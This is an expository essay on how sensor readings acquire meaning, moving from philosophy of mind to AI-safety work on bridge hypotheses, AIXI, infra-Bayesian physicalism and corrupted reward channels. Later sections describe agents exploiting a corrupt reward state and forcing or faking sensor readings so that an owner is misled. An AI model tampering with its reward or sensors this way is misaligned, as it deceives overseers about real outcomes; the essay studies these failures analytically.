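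A built sensor's data sheet gives much of this framework, including the permitted temperatures, supply voltages and cable lengths. The designer chooses which quantities to hold steady based on what the sensor is for, but whether they stay steady is a matter of physics.

### Nearer links and good fakes

Even with the channel conditions settled, Dretske's definition doesn't pick out one link in the chain. The sound in the hallway carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and, by the xerox principle, that someone is pressing the button. Similarly, the array from a working camera carries information about the voltages on the chip, the light and the strawberry. The *distance problem* is to explain why the array is about the strawberry rather than the voltages or the light. The entry on causal theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a thought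 about a dog, which depends on the image of the dog on the retina as well as on the dog.

The other difficulty is explaining how a signal can be wrong if it is about whatever causes it. A fox in poor light may produce the same mental state as a dog. Foxes are then among the state's causes, so it means "dog or fox" and the person has made no mistake, even though it seems natural to say that the state means "dog" and the person is wrong. This is usually called the *disjunction problem*. By the same reasoning, a "yes" from the strawberry detector means "strawberry or good fake", so a "yes" to a photograph isn't an error, and even a badly built detector could never be wrong.

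Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only the causes that operate under normal conditions determine what a state means. In good light and at close range, people rarely mistake foxes for dogs. The encyclopedia gives several objections. Dogs and retinal images of dogs both cause the state in good light, so the proposal doesn't solve the distance problem. The state might also mean "dog in good light" rather than "dog". Even if it does mean "dog" in good light, the proposal doesn't explain why it means the same at dusk, when the mistakes happen.

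A manufacturer could specify normal conditions for a strawberry detector, such as a field where nobody holds up photographs. That would exclude many fakes, but she would choose those conditions because she already had strawberries in mind.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor proposed a solution in 1987 and developed it in 1990. Suppose dogs and some foxes cause the same mental state in a person. Fodor's idea was that foxes cause it only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, but if the person learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still cause it. This *asymmetric dependence* makes the state mean "dog" and makes it a mistake when a fox causes it. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, contrasts this with Dretske's account of functions, which relies on history. Fodor's dependencies hold at a single time, so nobody has to know where the state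 came from.

The distance problem looks serious because dogs cause the visual state only through patterns on the retina, so their influence seems to depend on the patterns and not the other way round. Fodor replied that it doesn't depend on any particular pattern. Without the pattern a dog produces when seen from the left, dogs would still cause the state from every other angle. Their influence depends only on the complete set of patterns. That set is open-ended, because people keep learning new signs of a dog, and Fodor denied that a state could be about an open-ended list.

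The reply is much weaker for a built detector with a fixed program. The set of arrays that make it output "yes" may be enormous, but it's finite and complete, so "one of these arrays" remains a possible meaning. Also, if a plastic strawberry produces exactly the same array as a real one, no change to the program will make it reject the plastic one and still accept the real one. The dependence is therefore symmetric within the program. It becomes asymmetric only if one includes the engineers, who would repair a detector that missed strawberries but welcome one that ignored plastic. Their purpose would then supply the asymmetry that Fodor wanted causal laws to supply.

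Another objection is that the theory is circular. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that Fodor explains error as the misapplication of a symbol, and that the notion of applying a symbol depends on the concepts he was supposed to explain. Fodor replied that asymmetric dependence is a relation between causal laws, which one can state without mentioning meaning. The definition does avoid mentioning meaning, but it doesn't explain why the laws should depend on each other in that order. A natural explanation is that the person means "dog".

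### What a frog's eye is for

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead base their theories on biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines a thing's function, roughly, as what natural selection favoured things of its type for doing. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because they were selected for it. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a mental state can fail to do what states of its type are for, which is how these theories allow for error.

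Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. In an example from *Teleosemantics* (2016), the producer is a monkey that gives a call, and the consumers are the monkeys that respond. The call's content is the circumstance in which the consumers' behaviour would help them survive. If they climb trees, which helps against leopards, the call is about leopards. The theory has an answer to the distance problem because a sound wave reaching the monkeys' ears does not in itself make climbing useful, so the call is not about the sound wave.

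Neander focuses on the system that produces the signal. According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, she holds that a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. Rival versions say "covarying with F", which doesn't require F to be a cause. Neander answers the distance problem by saying that an eye responds to light as a means of responding to objects, but not the reverse.

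The standard test case is a frog that snaps at flies but also at lead pellets tossed past it. Cells in its visual system react to small, dark, moving things, so their activity could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". These were mostly the same objects in the ponds where frogs evolved, so selection for catching one was selection for catching the others. Fodor pressed this point in 1990, and PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists the lack of determinate functions as the main objection to teleological theories.

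Millikan can reply that snapping helped frogs because it put food in their stomachs, so the signal means "food" and is wrong when a pellet triggers it. Neander can reply that the sensory cells were selected to react to small, dark, moving things, so the signal describes the pellet accurately and the harm comes only when the frog swallows it. Both answers are definite, but they conflict. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer the objection and finds a consensus that none of them is convincing. In the discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan goes further and doubts that any theory based on information or function yields contents as precise as those people ascribe to thoughts.

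Although theories of the mind can't use a designer's intentions, because they would be explaining one thought by means of another, an engineer can simply ask a sensor's designer what it is meant to detect. But the frog's problem can return when a device has more than one designer. Suppose a supplier sells a module that detects small red objects, and a robot maker buys it to find ripe strawberries. When a plastic strawberry sets it off, the supplier can say that the module worked perfectly and the robot maker can call it a false alarm, and each is right relative to their own purpose.

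### The coin detector in Panama

In the 1980s Daniel Dennett used a vending machine to argue that only purposes of this kind determine what a signal is about. The machine contains a device that accepts US quarters. A quarter normally puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, but some worthless metal discs do so too. Better detectors exist, but at some point accepting a few bad coins is cheaper than improving the detector. Dennett argued that the device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-discs, because the people who designed, built, own and use it share the intention that it detect quarters.

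Now someone moves the machine to Panama. According to Dennett, Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from US quarter stock, and standard vending machines couldn't distinguish them from US quarters. Nothing inside the device has changed, but in Panama the same internal state means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and a US quarter counts as a fake. The state's meaning when the first quarter-balboa arrives depends on why the machine is there. If the local soft-drink company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, it has correctly detected one, but if the machine arrived by mistake, the state means nothing until somebody notices that it's useful.

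Dennett's opponents accepted all of this, but Fodor called such cases irrelevant because artefacts have only *derived intentionality*, a meaning they get from people. He believed that human thoughts have *original intentionality*, which they don't get from anything else. Dennett replied by imagining a robot that someone builds to protect their hibernating body until the 25th century. The robot has to plan, learn, form alliances and report on its own states. If it has only derived intentionality because it was built to serve somebody, the same should be true of humans, because natural selection shaped them in ways that preserved their genes. Natural selection also has no intentions to consult. Dennett concluded that when two accounts of a function are equally well supported, no deeper fact determines which is right, whether the function belongs to a vending machine, a frog or a person.

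Dretske answered that a machine or an animal could acquire functions of its own by learning from experience, without anyone assigning them. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when the meaning is still forming, and the time afterwards, when errors become possible. (The section on goals returns to detectors that learn a concept from labelled examples.) Others find it obvious that someone who thinks "horse" has a definite thought. Dennett hasn't proved them wrong, because he shows only that the available theories don't yield a definite meaning, not that no theory could.

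For a built sensor, however, the two sides agree that its meaning comes from the people who make and use it. Those people can change their minds, or may never have decided. If nobody thought about plastic strawberries when designing the detector, there may be no answer yet to whether a "yes" to one is an error, and inspecting the camera and the program more closely won't supply it. A toy factory could buy the same detector to count plastic strawberries, and then a "yes" to a real one would be a false alarm. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong similarly thinks that what counts as tampering depends on the intended goal.

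## What readings alone cannot establish

Even when a sensor's owners have settled what it is meant to detect, an agent that receives its readings still has to find out whether the channel works. Often the readings are its only evidence, so it has to infer the state of the world and the condition of the channel together, from data that depend on both.

### One thermometer and two unknowns

An agent reads a thermometer that shows only "high" or "low". Warm and cold weather are equally likely. The thermometer is either normal or inverted, and an inverted one shows "low" on warm days and "high" on cold ones. The agent's prior probability that the thermometer is inverted is 1%.

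| Weather | Thermometer | Prior | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | Normal | 49.5% | High |
| Warm | Inverted | 0.5% | Low |
| Cold | Normal | 49.5% | Low |
| Cold | Inverted | 0.5% | High |

A high reading rules out the two middle rows. The other two keep their ratio of 99 to 1, so the agent is now 99% sure it's warm. But the probability that the thermometer is inverted is still 1%, because both kinds of thermometer show "high" half the time.

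More readings don't change this. Suppose each day is independently warm or cold with equal probability, and the thermometer shows high, low, high over three days. A normal thermometer shows this if the weather was warm, cold, warm, and an inverted one shows it if the weather was cold, warm, cold. Both sequences have a probability of 1/8. The same holds for a thousand readings. The days don't have to be independent, as long as every sequence of weather is as likely as the same sequence with warm and cold swapped.

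The agent's mistakes are also perfectly correlated. After 1,000 readings it's 99% sure about the weather on each day, so the expected number of mistakes is ten. But it can't make ten mistakes, because it's either right about all 1,000 days or wrong about all of them.

The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. Write s for the state of the world and c for the condition of the channel. If the pairs (s, c) and (s′, c′) give the same probability to every possible series of readings, then

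P(s, c | readings) / P(s′, c′ | readings) = P(s, c) / P(s′, c′)

whatever the readings turn out to be. Statisticians call such pairs *observationally equivalent*. The pixel value of 1,564 was a case of this, since several combinations of light, heat and gain produced it. Readings constrain only the combination of world and channel, and the prior decides how to divide it up.

The agent can learn more if the prior for the weather isn't symmetric. At a place where 70% of days are warm, each low reading multiplies the odds of "inverted" by 7/3 and each high one divides them by the same factor. Six more low readings than high ones therefore multiply the odds by about 161, which raises the probability of "inverted" from 1% to 62%. But the agent has to get the 70% figure from another source. If it must learn the climate from the same thermometer, and considers a mostly warm place and a mostly cold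 one equally plausible, the probability of "inverted" stays at 1%, because a cold place with a normal thermometer and a warm place with an inverted one explain a long run of low readings equally well.

A second channel can also help. Suppose a camera shows ice on half of cold days and, by mistake, on 1% of warm days. If the thermometer shows "high" while the camera shows ice, the probability of "inverted" rises from 1% to about 34%, and a second such day raises it to about 96%. This calculation assumes that the camera's observation model is correct and that its errors on the two days are independent.

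### Bridge hypotheses

The agent in this example at least knew that its input came from a thermometer. A more general learner has to work out where in the world its inputs come from. A *bridge hypothesis* is a hypothesis about which part of the modelled world produces the agent's inputs, and how. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger introduced the idea in 2013 with an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives a series of colours (cyan, yellow and magenta):

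CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai models the world as a grid of nine tiles, each white, grey or black, and places itself on the middle tile. It assumes that each group of four colours reports the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Bensinger compares two hypotheses that fit all sixteen colours:

| | Bridge | Laws of the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Cyan means black, yellow means white, magenta means grey | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with several exceptions for tiles caught between others |
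| B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, without exceptions |

So the cyan in the third group, which comes from the north, could be due to an odd law of nature or to an odd feature of Cai's eyesight. Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics. Unlike the two kinds of thermometer, A and B predict different colours later on, so further inputs can distinguish them. But an agent can usually save a failing hypothesis by adding another exception to the physics or the bridge, so it needs a prior that penalises exceptions in both. If the prior doesn't penalise complicated bridges, the agent could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some part of the agent's experience. If the agent insists on an extremely simple bridge, it will conclude that the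 world is made of objects shaped just like its inputs.

Designers could build in one fixed bridge hypothesis, but they would have to be certain how the hardware produces the inputs, and the agent couldn't correct the hypothesis after somebody replaced the camera. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger says he thinks an agent probably couldn't manage without any, because learning requires one process that collects data and another that changes in response to the data. Without a bridge between them, Cai would collect colour data but learn nothing from it.

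The only alternative Bensinger knew of was updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses a complete plan for all possible inputs, so it never has to revise a hypothesis. Bensinger admitted that he didn't understand the theory well enough to say whether it solves the problem. One commenter suggested mapping every hypothesis onto an innate model of reality that already includes the bridging rules, though someone would still have to get that model right. Another doubted that anyone should try to get rid of bridges.

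John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, calls a more general version of this difficulty the *indexing problem*. An engineer has a causal model with variables a, b and c, and someone she hired to study the system reports that "X = 2". To use this number, she has to decide which variable it belongs to. People usually rely on names, but names can be misleading. A database field called "date" might contain the day somebody signed a document or the day it was delivered. Wentworth's solution, which takes more work, is to model how the data was produced, for example by reading the code that fills in the field.

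This is harder for an agent that is part of the world it models, because its model has to be smaller than the world. Wentworth suggests compressing the model the way a program does, by describing a repeated part once and calling it many times. He imagines a debugger showing the value 7 from a program that calls itself, at a call somewhere between ten and twenty levels deep. The agent must match the 7 to the right call without being sure which one it is, and its compressed model doesn't list the calls separately. Wentworth had only a sketch of a solution.

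### What AIXI gains and loses without a bridge

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its inputs. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. AIXI discards programs whose outputs don't match the inputs so far, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. No real computer could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs, but researchers use it as a standard for learning in an unknown environment.

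AIXI doesn't need an explicit bridge because each program outputs the readings directly. One program might simulate the weather and a normal thermometer, while another simulates the opposite weather and an inverted thermometer. If both output the same readings, AIXI can predict well without choosing between them. It can also learn a lot about its sensors. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagines an AIXI that holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and sees the room upside down. By experimenting, it can work out that the glass flipped the picture, not the room.

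The disadvantage is that a program can output the right bits, and so be a good hypothesis, without containing a variable that anyone can identify as the temperature. To make an agent care about the temperature and not the thermometer, people would have to find such a variable in every program that AIXI considers.

The other problem concerns the link closest to the agent, the computer it runs on. Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI's model puts a barrier between agent and world that only sensory bits and action bits can cross. But a real machine's surroundings can affect it in other ways. In his best-known example, AIXI drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. All its hypotheses predict some further input, so it can't represent the possibility that the inputs will stop. One could add programs that halt to its hypotheses, but the shortest program that fits the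 data so far won't include a halt instruction, because the inputs have never stopped and the instruction would add length without improving the fit.

Another commenter objected that if this better kind of reasoning is itself a computer program, it is already among AIXI's hypotheses. This is partly right, since some of the programs simulate a world containing a computer and an anvil. But AIXI's actions enter each program from outside, so no event inside the simulated world can change how AIXI chooses them. AIXI can therefore predict that the camera picture will go black, but not that AIXI itself will stop choosing actions.

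The prior weights also depend on the choice of programming language, or more exactly of a universal Turing machine, because that choice affects how long each program is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses this problem for the prediction method that AIXI uses. In one language, an inverted thermometer might take seven more bits to describe than a normal one, which makes it 128 times less likely. In another, it might take only one more bit. A standard response is that predictions from different priors converge as data come in. But this convergence can't help choose between world-and-channel pairs that predict the same readings, because the ratio of their probabilities is set by the language and no amount of data changes it.

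### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is a formal attempt to describe an agent that treats itself as part of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. It is meant to help with *naturalized induction*, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. Kosoy discusses this use in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

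Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from the fact that the laws of physics don't give any observer a special position. A standard agent therefore has to add rules to its physics that specify which part of the universe ends up as pixels in its camera. These rules can be longer than the laws themselves, which fits badly with a preference for simple hypotheses. For an ideal learner, a thousand extra bits lead to at most about a thousand bits' worth of wrong predictions, which isn't much, but Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can suffer far more. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right password of n binary digits may need on the order of 2ⁿ attempts.

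Their example of a towel on the camera shows how such an agent could go wrong. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of an input, but the corresponding physical event is complicated to describe. The hypothesis "physics works as usual until all pixels are black, and then changes completely" is therefore only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. An agent like AIXI would be seriously uncertain about what happens to the world when somebody covers its camera. A hypothesis written in terms of physical objects would become much more complex if it made an exception for a towel over the lens, which is an unremarkable event in those terms.

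In their theory, each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. It includes the outputs because an agent with limited computing power doesn't know what every program outputs. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a physical state runs a program if the state would have to be different for the program to have a different output. For example, a pocket calculator might run a program whose output is 0 or 1 and display the result. If the output were 1, the display couldn't show 0, so the calculator's state depends on the program's output. A rock would be the same whatever the output was, so it isn't running the program.

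The agent finds its place in the universe by determining which inputs the universe runs its source code on. If the universe runs the code on a history that ends with "high", a copy of the agent has received that reading. The same rule applies to every hypothesis, so the agent doesn't need a separate bridge in each one, as other agents do.

Kosoy explains in a comment why ordinary probability theory isn't enough. If a program's output is already settled, then every physical state is compatible with that output and only that output, so the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes. The agent needs a kind of uncertainty that has no single probability. Infra-Bayesianism represents this uncertainty with a set of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set.

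None of this gives the agent new evidence about its thermometer. A universe with a normal thermometer and one with an inverted thermometer can still give the agent exactly the same readings. The change is to the prior, which no longer favors a hypothesis for being simple from the agent's own point of view. This should at least handle the towel case.

Kosoy considers the *monotonicity principle* the strongest objection. In the original theory, running more programs in the universe can't make an outcome worse for the agent. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, then seeing neither must be its worst outcome and seeing both its best. For a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. A reader pointed out that people can easily imagine things worse than death and asked how the theory could model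 them. Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know", but the reply also listed possible solutions. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the monotonicity requirement the theory's biggest limitation and offers new definitions that drop it.

The theory is still far from an agent someone could build. The original post established basic mathematical properties but didn't prove that such an agent learns any faster. Several commenters said they couldn't follow the mathematics, so outside criticism may have been limited.

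### When any reward might be corrupt

A more direct result deals with rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. It always knows which state it's in, but the reward it sees may differ from the true one. They write this as

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

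R(s) is the true reward in state s, R̂(s) is the reward that the agent observes there, and C_s is the *corruption function*, which describes how the channel turns R(s) into R̂(s). In one example, a household robot stands in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. In this state, C_s turns every true reward into 1. The set-up is called a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

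They measure a policy by its *regret*, which is how much less total true reward it collects than the best policy would have. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

The proof uses the same trick as the inverted thermometer. Take any world with true reward R and corruption C. Construct a second world with

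R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

In the second world, the true reward of each state s is 1 − R(s), so good and bad states are swapped. The channel flips this reward back before corrupting it as in the first world, so the observed reward is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the first world. The agent therefore sees the same histories with the same probabilities in both worlds and behaves the same way.

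Over t steps, a policy that collects a total true reward of G in the first world collects t − G in the second. Let M be the highest and m the lowest total that any policy can get in the first world. The highest total in the second world is then t − m. The policy's regret is

- M − G in the first world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the second.

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret that any policy can have in the first world. We complete the proof by choosing the first world to make M − m as large as possible.

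For example, suppose that over 100 steps in the first world, the best policy collects 90, the worst collects 10, and the agent's policy collects 70. The agent's regret is 20. In the second world, the agent's policy collects 30 and the best policy collects 90, so the agent's regret is 60. Changing the agent's policy can shift regret from one world to the other, but the two regrets always add up to 80.

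Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead could also be wrong, since the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. The theorem is also about the worst case. An agent with a prior that favours uncorrupted channels can do well in most worlds, just as the agent with the thermometer is right about the weather 99% of the time. But the agent's confidence in its channel comes from the prior, and it can't confirm that confidence from the rewards it observes.

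### Assumptions that make learning possible

Avoiding the theorem's conclusion requires restricting the possible corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states may be known to be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the equipment, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

They prove that this isn't enough, because two kinds of agent can still do almost as badly as possible. One maximises the observed reward, while the other treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. Both can fail even in an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and many states have a high true reward.

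Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting all ten, the agent settles in the state that shows 1.0. But it would have made the same observations if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 were worth 1.0. The agent would then get 0.9 less reward than it could at every step, forever. The second kind of agent doesn't value a high number for its own sake, but it still settles in that state because it never gets any evidence about which states are corrupt.

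The problem arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward sensor fails in the shower, every observation of the shower's reward comes from a failed sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For instance, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. If the robot is dry when it asks, water on the sensor can't affect the answer.

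They show that an agent can learn the complete true reward function if, for each state, it can observe that state's reward

1. from at least one safe state, or
2. from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. With q = 1 and three states to observe from, at most one observation is wrong, so at least two are correct and agree. The average regret per step of an agent that maximises expected true reward then tends to zero, though this may take a long time. In the proof, the agent explores at random, and for a world with 25 states, four actions and no more than five steps between any two states, the upper limit on the expected learning time is over 300 billion steps. A more sensible exploration strategy would presumably be much faster.

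Ordinary reward learning meets neither condition if there is any corruption. Learning from stories can meet the second, because a story can describe any state and the agent can hear stories in many places. Human evaluations given in the laboratory can meet the first. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly carry information about nearby states, where the agent may misperceive those actions.

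The conditions also depend on the agent knowing which state it's in and on the corruption function staying fixed. Everitt and colleagues list both as open questions, including the case where the agent can influence the corruption.

Decoupled feedback also needs someone or something that can determine the true reward. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes two states that produce identical observations, and two hypotheses that assign them opposite rewards. An agent can't determine by experiment which hypothesis is right, so it can't learn what to do. Kosoy suggests defining rewards in terms of what the agent could observe if it ran the right experiment. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight may see every ball clearly and still not know which metal is heavier, but it can weigh one. She proves that for any reward of this kind, some experiment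 gives an estimate that is correct on average.

Such an experiment can be destructive. In another of her examples, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look causes the machinery to ruin them. Her definition also treats two states as the same if no experiment available to the agent distinguishes them. If the agent has only a webcam, a reward of this kind can't be higher for a real strawberry than for a perfect plastic one.

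When better feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*. The agent picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest observed reward. This works best if good states are common and corrupt ones are rare. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense above, the average regret is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the other two agents in the worst case.

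The test used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The test compared quantilising agents with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action leads to. One version usually took the action with the highest estimate. The other, softmax, chose at random but favoured higher estimates. The table shows the average true reward in 100 runs of a million steps each.

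| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was about 0.92, so anyone looking only at the readings would have thought it was doing very well. The quantilising agents had a similar observed reward and usually a much higher true reward, but their results varied a lot between runs, depending on which tile they picked.

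In the column for one goal tile, the results are lower than the simple rule predicts, and much lower with the highest threshold. Empty tiles are below all three thresholds, so by that rule the agent should choose evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt one and average about 0.45 whatever the threshold is. With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to the rule's predictions of 0.60 and 0.72. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles but don't explain why. The simulations didn't include decoupled feedback, which other researchers tested later.

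### Three thermometers and a shared error

The majority vote in the theorem is a form of redundancy, which engineers also use for ordinary sensors. Suppose three thermometers hang in a room at 20 degrees and read 25, 20 and 20. If at most one is faulty, it must be the first, because otherwise two working thermometers would disagree by five degrees. With only two thermometers, reading 25 and 20, the disagreement would show that at least one was faulty, but not which.

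The conclusion depends on at most one thermometer being faulty. If the room is at 20 degrees and two of the three thermometers read 5 degrees too high, the readings are 25, 25 and 20, and the vote rejects the only correct one. If all three read 5 degrees too high, the readings are 25, 25 and 25, which are identical to those of three accurate thermometers in a room at 25 degrees.

Shared errors are often the main risk in a system with redundant sensors. If each of three thermometers has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that two or more are faulty is about 0.03%. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the factory calibrated the whole batch wrongly, that error is about three times as likely as independent faults to make a majority of the readings wrong. Adding two more thermometers from the same batch would make independent faults less likely to affect a majority, but would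 leave the 0.1% unchanged. The two inertial units on Ariane 501 had this weakness because they ran the same software.

The general case is easiest to state for linear sensors. Put the m readings in a list y and the n unknown quantities in a list x. If H is the matrix that describes how each sensor responds to each quantity, and f is the list of sensor errors, then, ignoring noise,

y = Hx + f

To check the sensors without knowing x, one looks for combinations of the readings in which x cancels out. Let W be a matrix whose rows are a complete set of such combinations, so that WH = 0. Then

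Wy = WHx + Wf = Wf

The result is called the *residual*, and it depends only on the errors. For the three thermometers, H is a column of three ones, and the residual can be a pair of differences, the first reading minus the second and the second minus the third. Errors of (5, 0, 0) give a residual of (5, 0), while errors of (5, 5, 5) give (0, 0).

The residual is zero exactly when f = Ha for some list a. In that case

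y = Hx + Ha = H(x + a)

and the readings are the same as if the sensors were perfect and the world had changed by a. So an error that looks like a change in the target leaves no residual. With m sensors and n unknowns (and sensors that can distinguish all the unknowns), there are m − n independent checks. More sensors add more checks, but for every possible change in the target there is still a pattern of errors that imitates it.

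Extra sensors can make that pattern less likely to occur by chance. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one rarely develop the same error of 5 degrees at the same time, because they fail for different reasons. This argument doesn't apply to deliberate tampering, such as by an intruder who knows H and changes all the readings consistently. Noise makes the problem slightly worse. Real sensors never agree exactly, so engineers ignore residuals below some threshold and miss small faults.

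Someone can still detect a shared error if they know the target from another source. Melting ice at normal pressure is at 0 degrees, so if all three thermometers read 5 in a bucket of it, their shared error is 5 degrees. The bucket has the same role as a safe state in the theorem. But the three readings could not have established its temperature, and somebody has to put the thermometers in it.

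## How an agent's own actions change what a reading shows

The agent whose thermometer might be inverted couldn't find out from a thousand readings, but it can get some evidence by trying to light a stove. Suppose the room is cold unless the stove burns, and the stove lights in 95% of attempts. If the thermometer shows "low" after an attempt, either the stove failed or the thermometer is inverted, and the probability of "inverted" rises from 1% to 16%. The same result with a second, independent stove raises it to 78%.

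The agent could also hold a burning match under the thermometer. A normal thermometer would then show "high" whatever the temperature of the room, so the reading would no longer be evidence about the room. If the thermometer's accuracy was measured while nobody interfered with it, that figure may not apply once an agent does.

### Seeing a reading and setting it

A barometer helps people predict storms because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Moving the needle by hand does nothing to the weather, and the new position is no evidence about the pressure. The psychologists Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, use this example to separate predictions from an observed event and predictions from the same event when somebody brings it about. For a sensor, the two quantities are P(target | reading) and P(target | do(reading)). If the reading has no effect on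 the target, then

P(target | do(reading)) = P(target)

so a forced reading leaves the prior where it was. The condition matters for a thermostat, where forcing the reading to "low" switches on the heating and so warms the room.

In 1,000 trials, 300 of them with a strawberry present, the strawberry detector reads "yes" 320 times if the agent leaves it alone, and 285 of those readings (89%) are correct. If the agent forces a "yes" in every trial, only 30% of the "yes" readings are correct, which is the prior probability of a strawberry.

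Now suppose the agent forces a "yes" in half of the trials without a strawberry, while the strawberries and the detector stay the same. That adds 350 false readings, and the detector still wrongly reads "yes" in 5% of the other 350 trials, or about 18. Only 285 of the roughly 653 "yes" readings are now correct, or 44%.

This case isn't a pure intervention, because the agent acts only when there is no strawberry, and Waldmann and Hagmayer require an intervention to be statistically independent of the causes of whatever one wants to predict. The reading therefore still carries some information about the strawberry, partly through the agent's choice. If the agent forced a "yes" in *every* trial without a strawberry and in no others, a "yes" would be correct 29% of the time, slightly less than the prior. A "no" would prove that there was a strawberry, because it could come only from a trial in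 which the detector missed one.

If the agent instead tosses a coin in each trial and forces a "yes" on heads, the probability of a strawberry after a "yes" is again about 44% for someone who knows about the coin but can't see how it landed. The agent can see it, so it should put the probability at 30% after heads, and at 89% after tails and a "yes". An owner who has never heard of the coin will go on believing 89% after every "yes", including the forced ones, and so can be misled even though the agent isn't.

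People seem to distinguish fairly well between observing an event and causing it. In one of Waldmann and Hagmayer's causal models, a substance P in an animal's blood raises the levels of H and X, and X raises the level of S. P is high in half of the animals. If H is observed to be high, S must be high too, but if an inoculation raises H, the probability that S is high is only 50%. In four experiments, participants predicted different outcomes for observed and manipulated events, although they had learned the relations only by watching.

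Pearl, who introduced the notation, defines do(X = x) as a hypothetical minimal intervention, so its effect doesn't depend on how somebody forces the value. A real action can change other things too. An agent that reaches for a photograph to hold in front of its camera may knock the strawberry off the table, and then the probability of a strawberry falls below 30%. What a reading shows after a real action therefore depends on what the action changed.

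### Wiping the lens and holding up a photograph

An agent that wants more "yes" readings from its strawberry detector can put a strawberry in front of the lens, which changes the target. It can also act on the channel. Wiping the lens or switching on a light makes the readings more accurate, while overwriting the output or holding up a photograph stops them from depending on whether a strawberry is there. The table shows some of these actions over 1,000 trials, 300 of which start with a strawberry present. It assumes that dirt on the lens reduces the detector's accuracy to 60%, both with and without a strawberry.

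| Situation | "Yes" with a strawberry | "Yes" without one | Number of "yes" readings | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean lens, no action | 95% | 5% | 320 | 89% |
| Agent adds a real strawberry in 350 trials | 95% | 5% | 635 | 97% |
| Agent forces a "yes" in 350 trials without a strawberry | 95% | 52.5% | 653 | 44% |
| Dirty lens, no action | 60% | 40% | 460 | 39% |
| Agent wipes the dirty lens | 95% | 5% | 320 | 89% |

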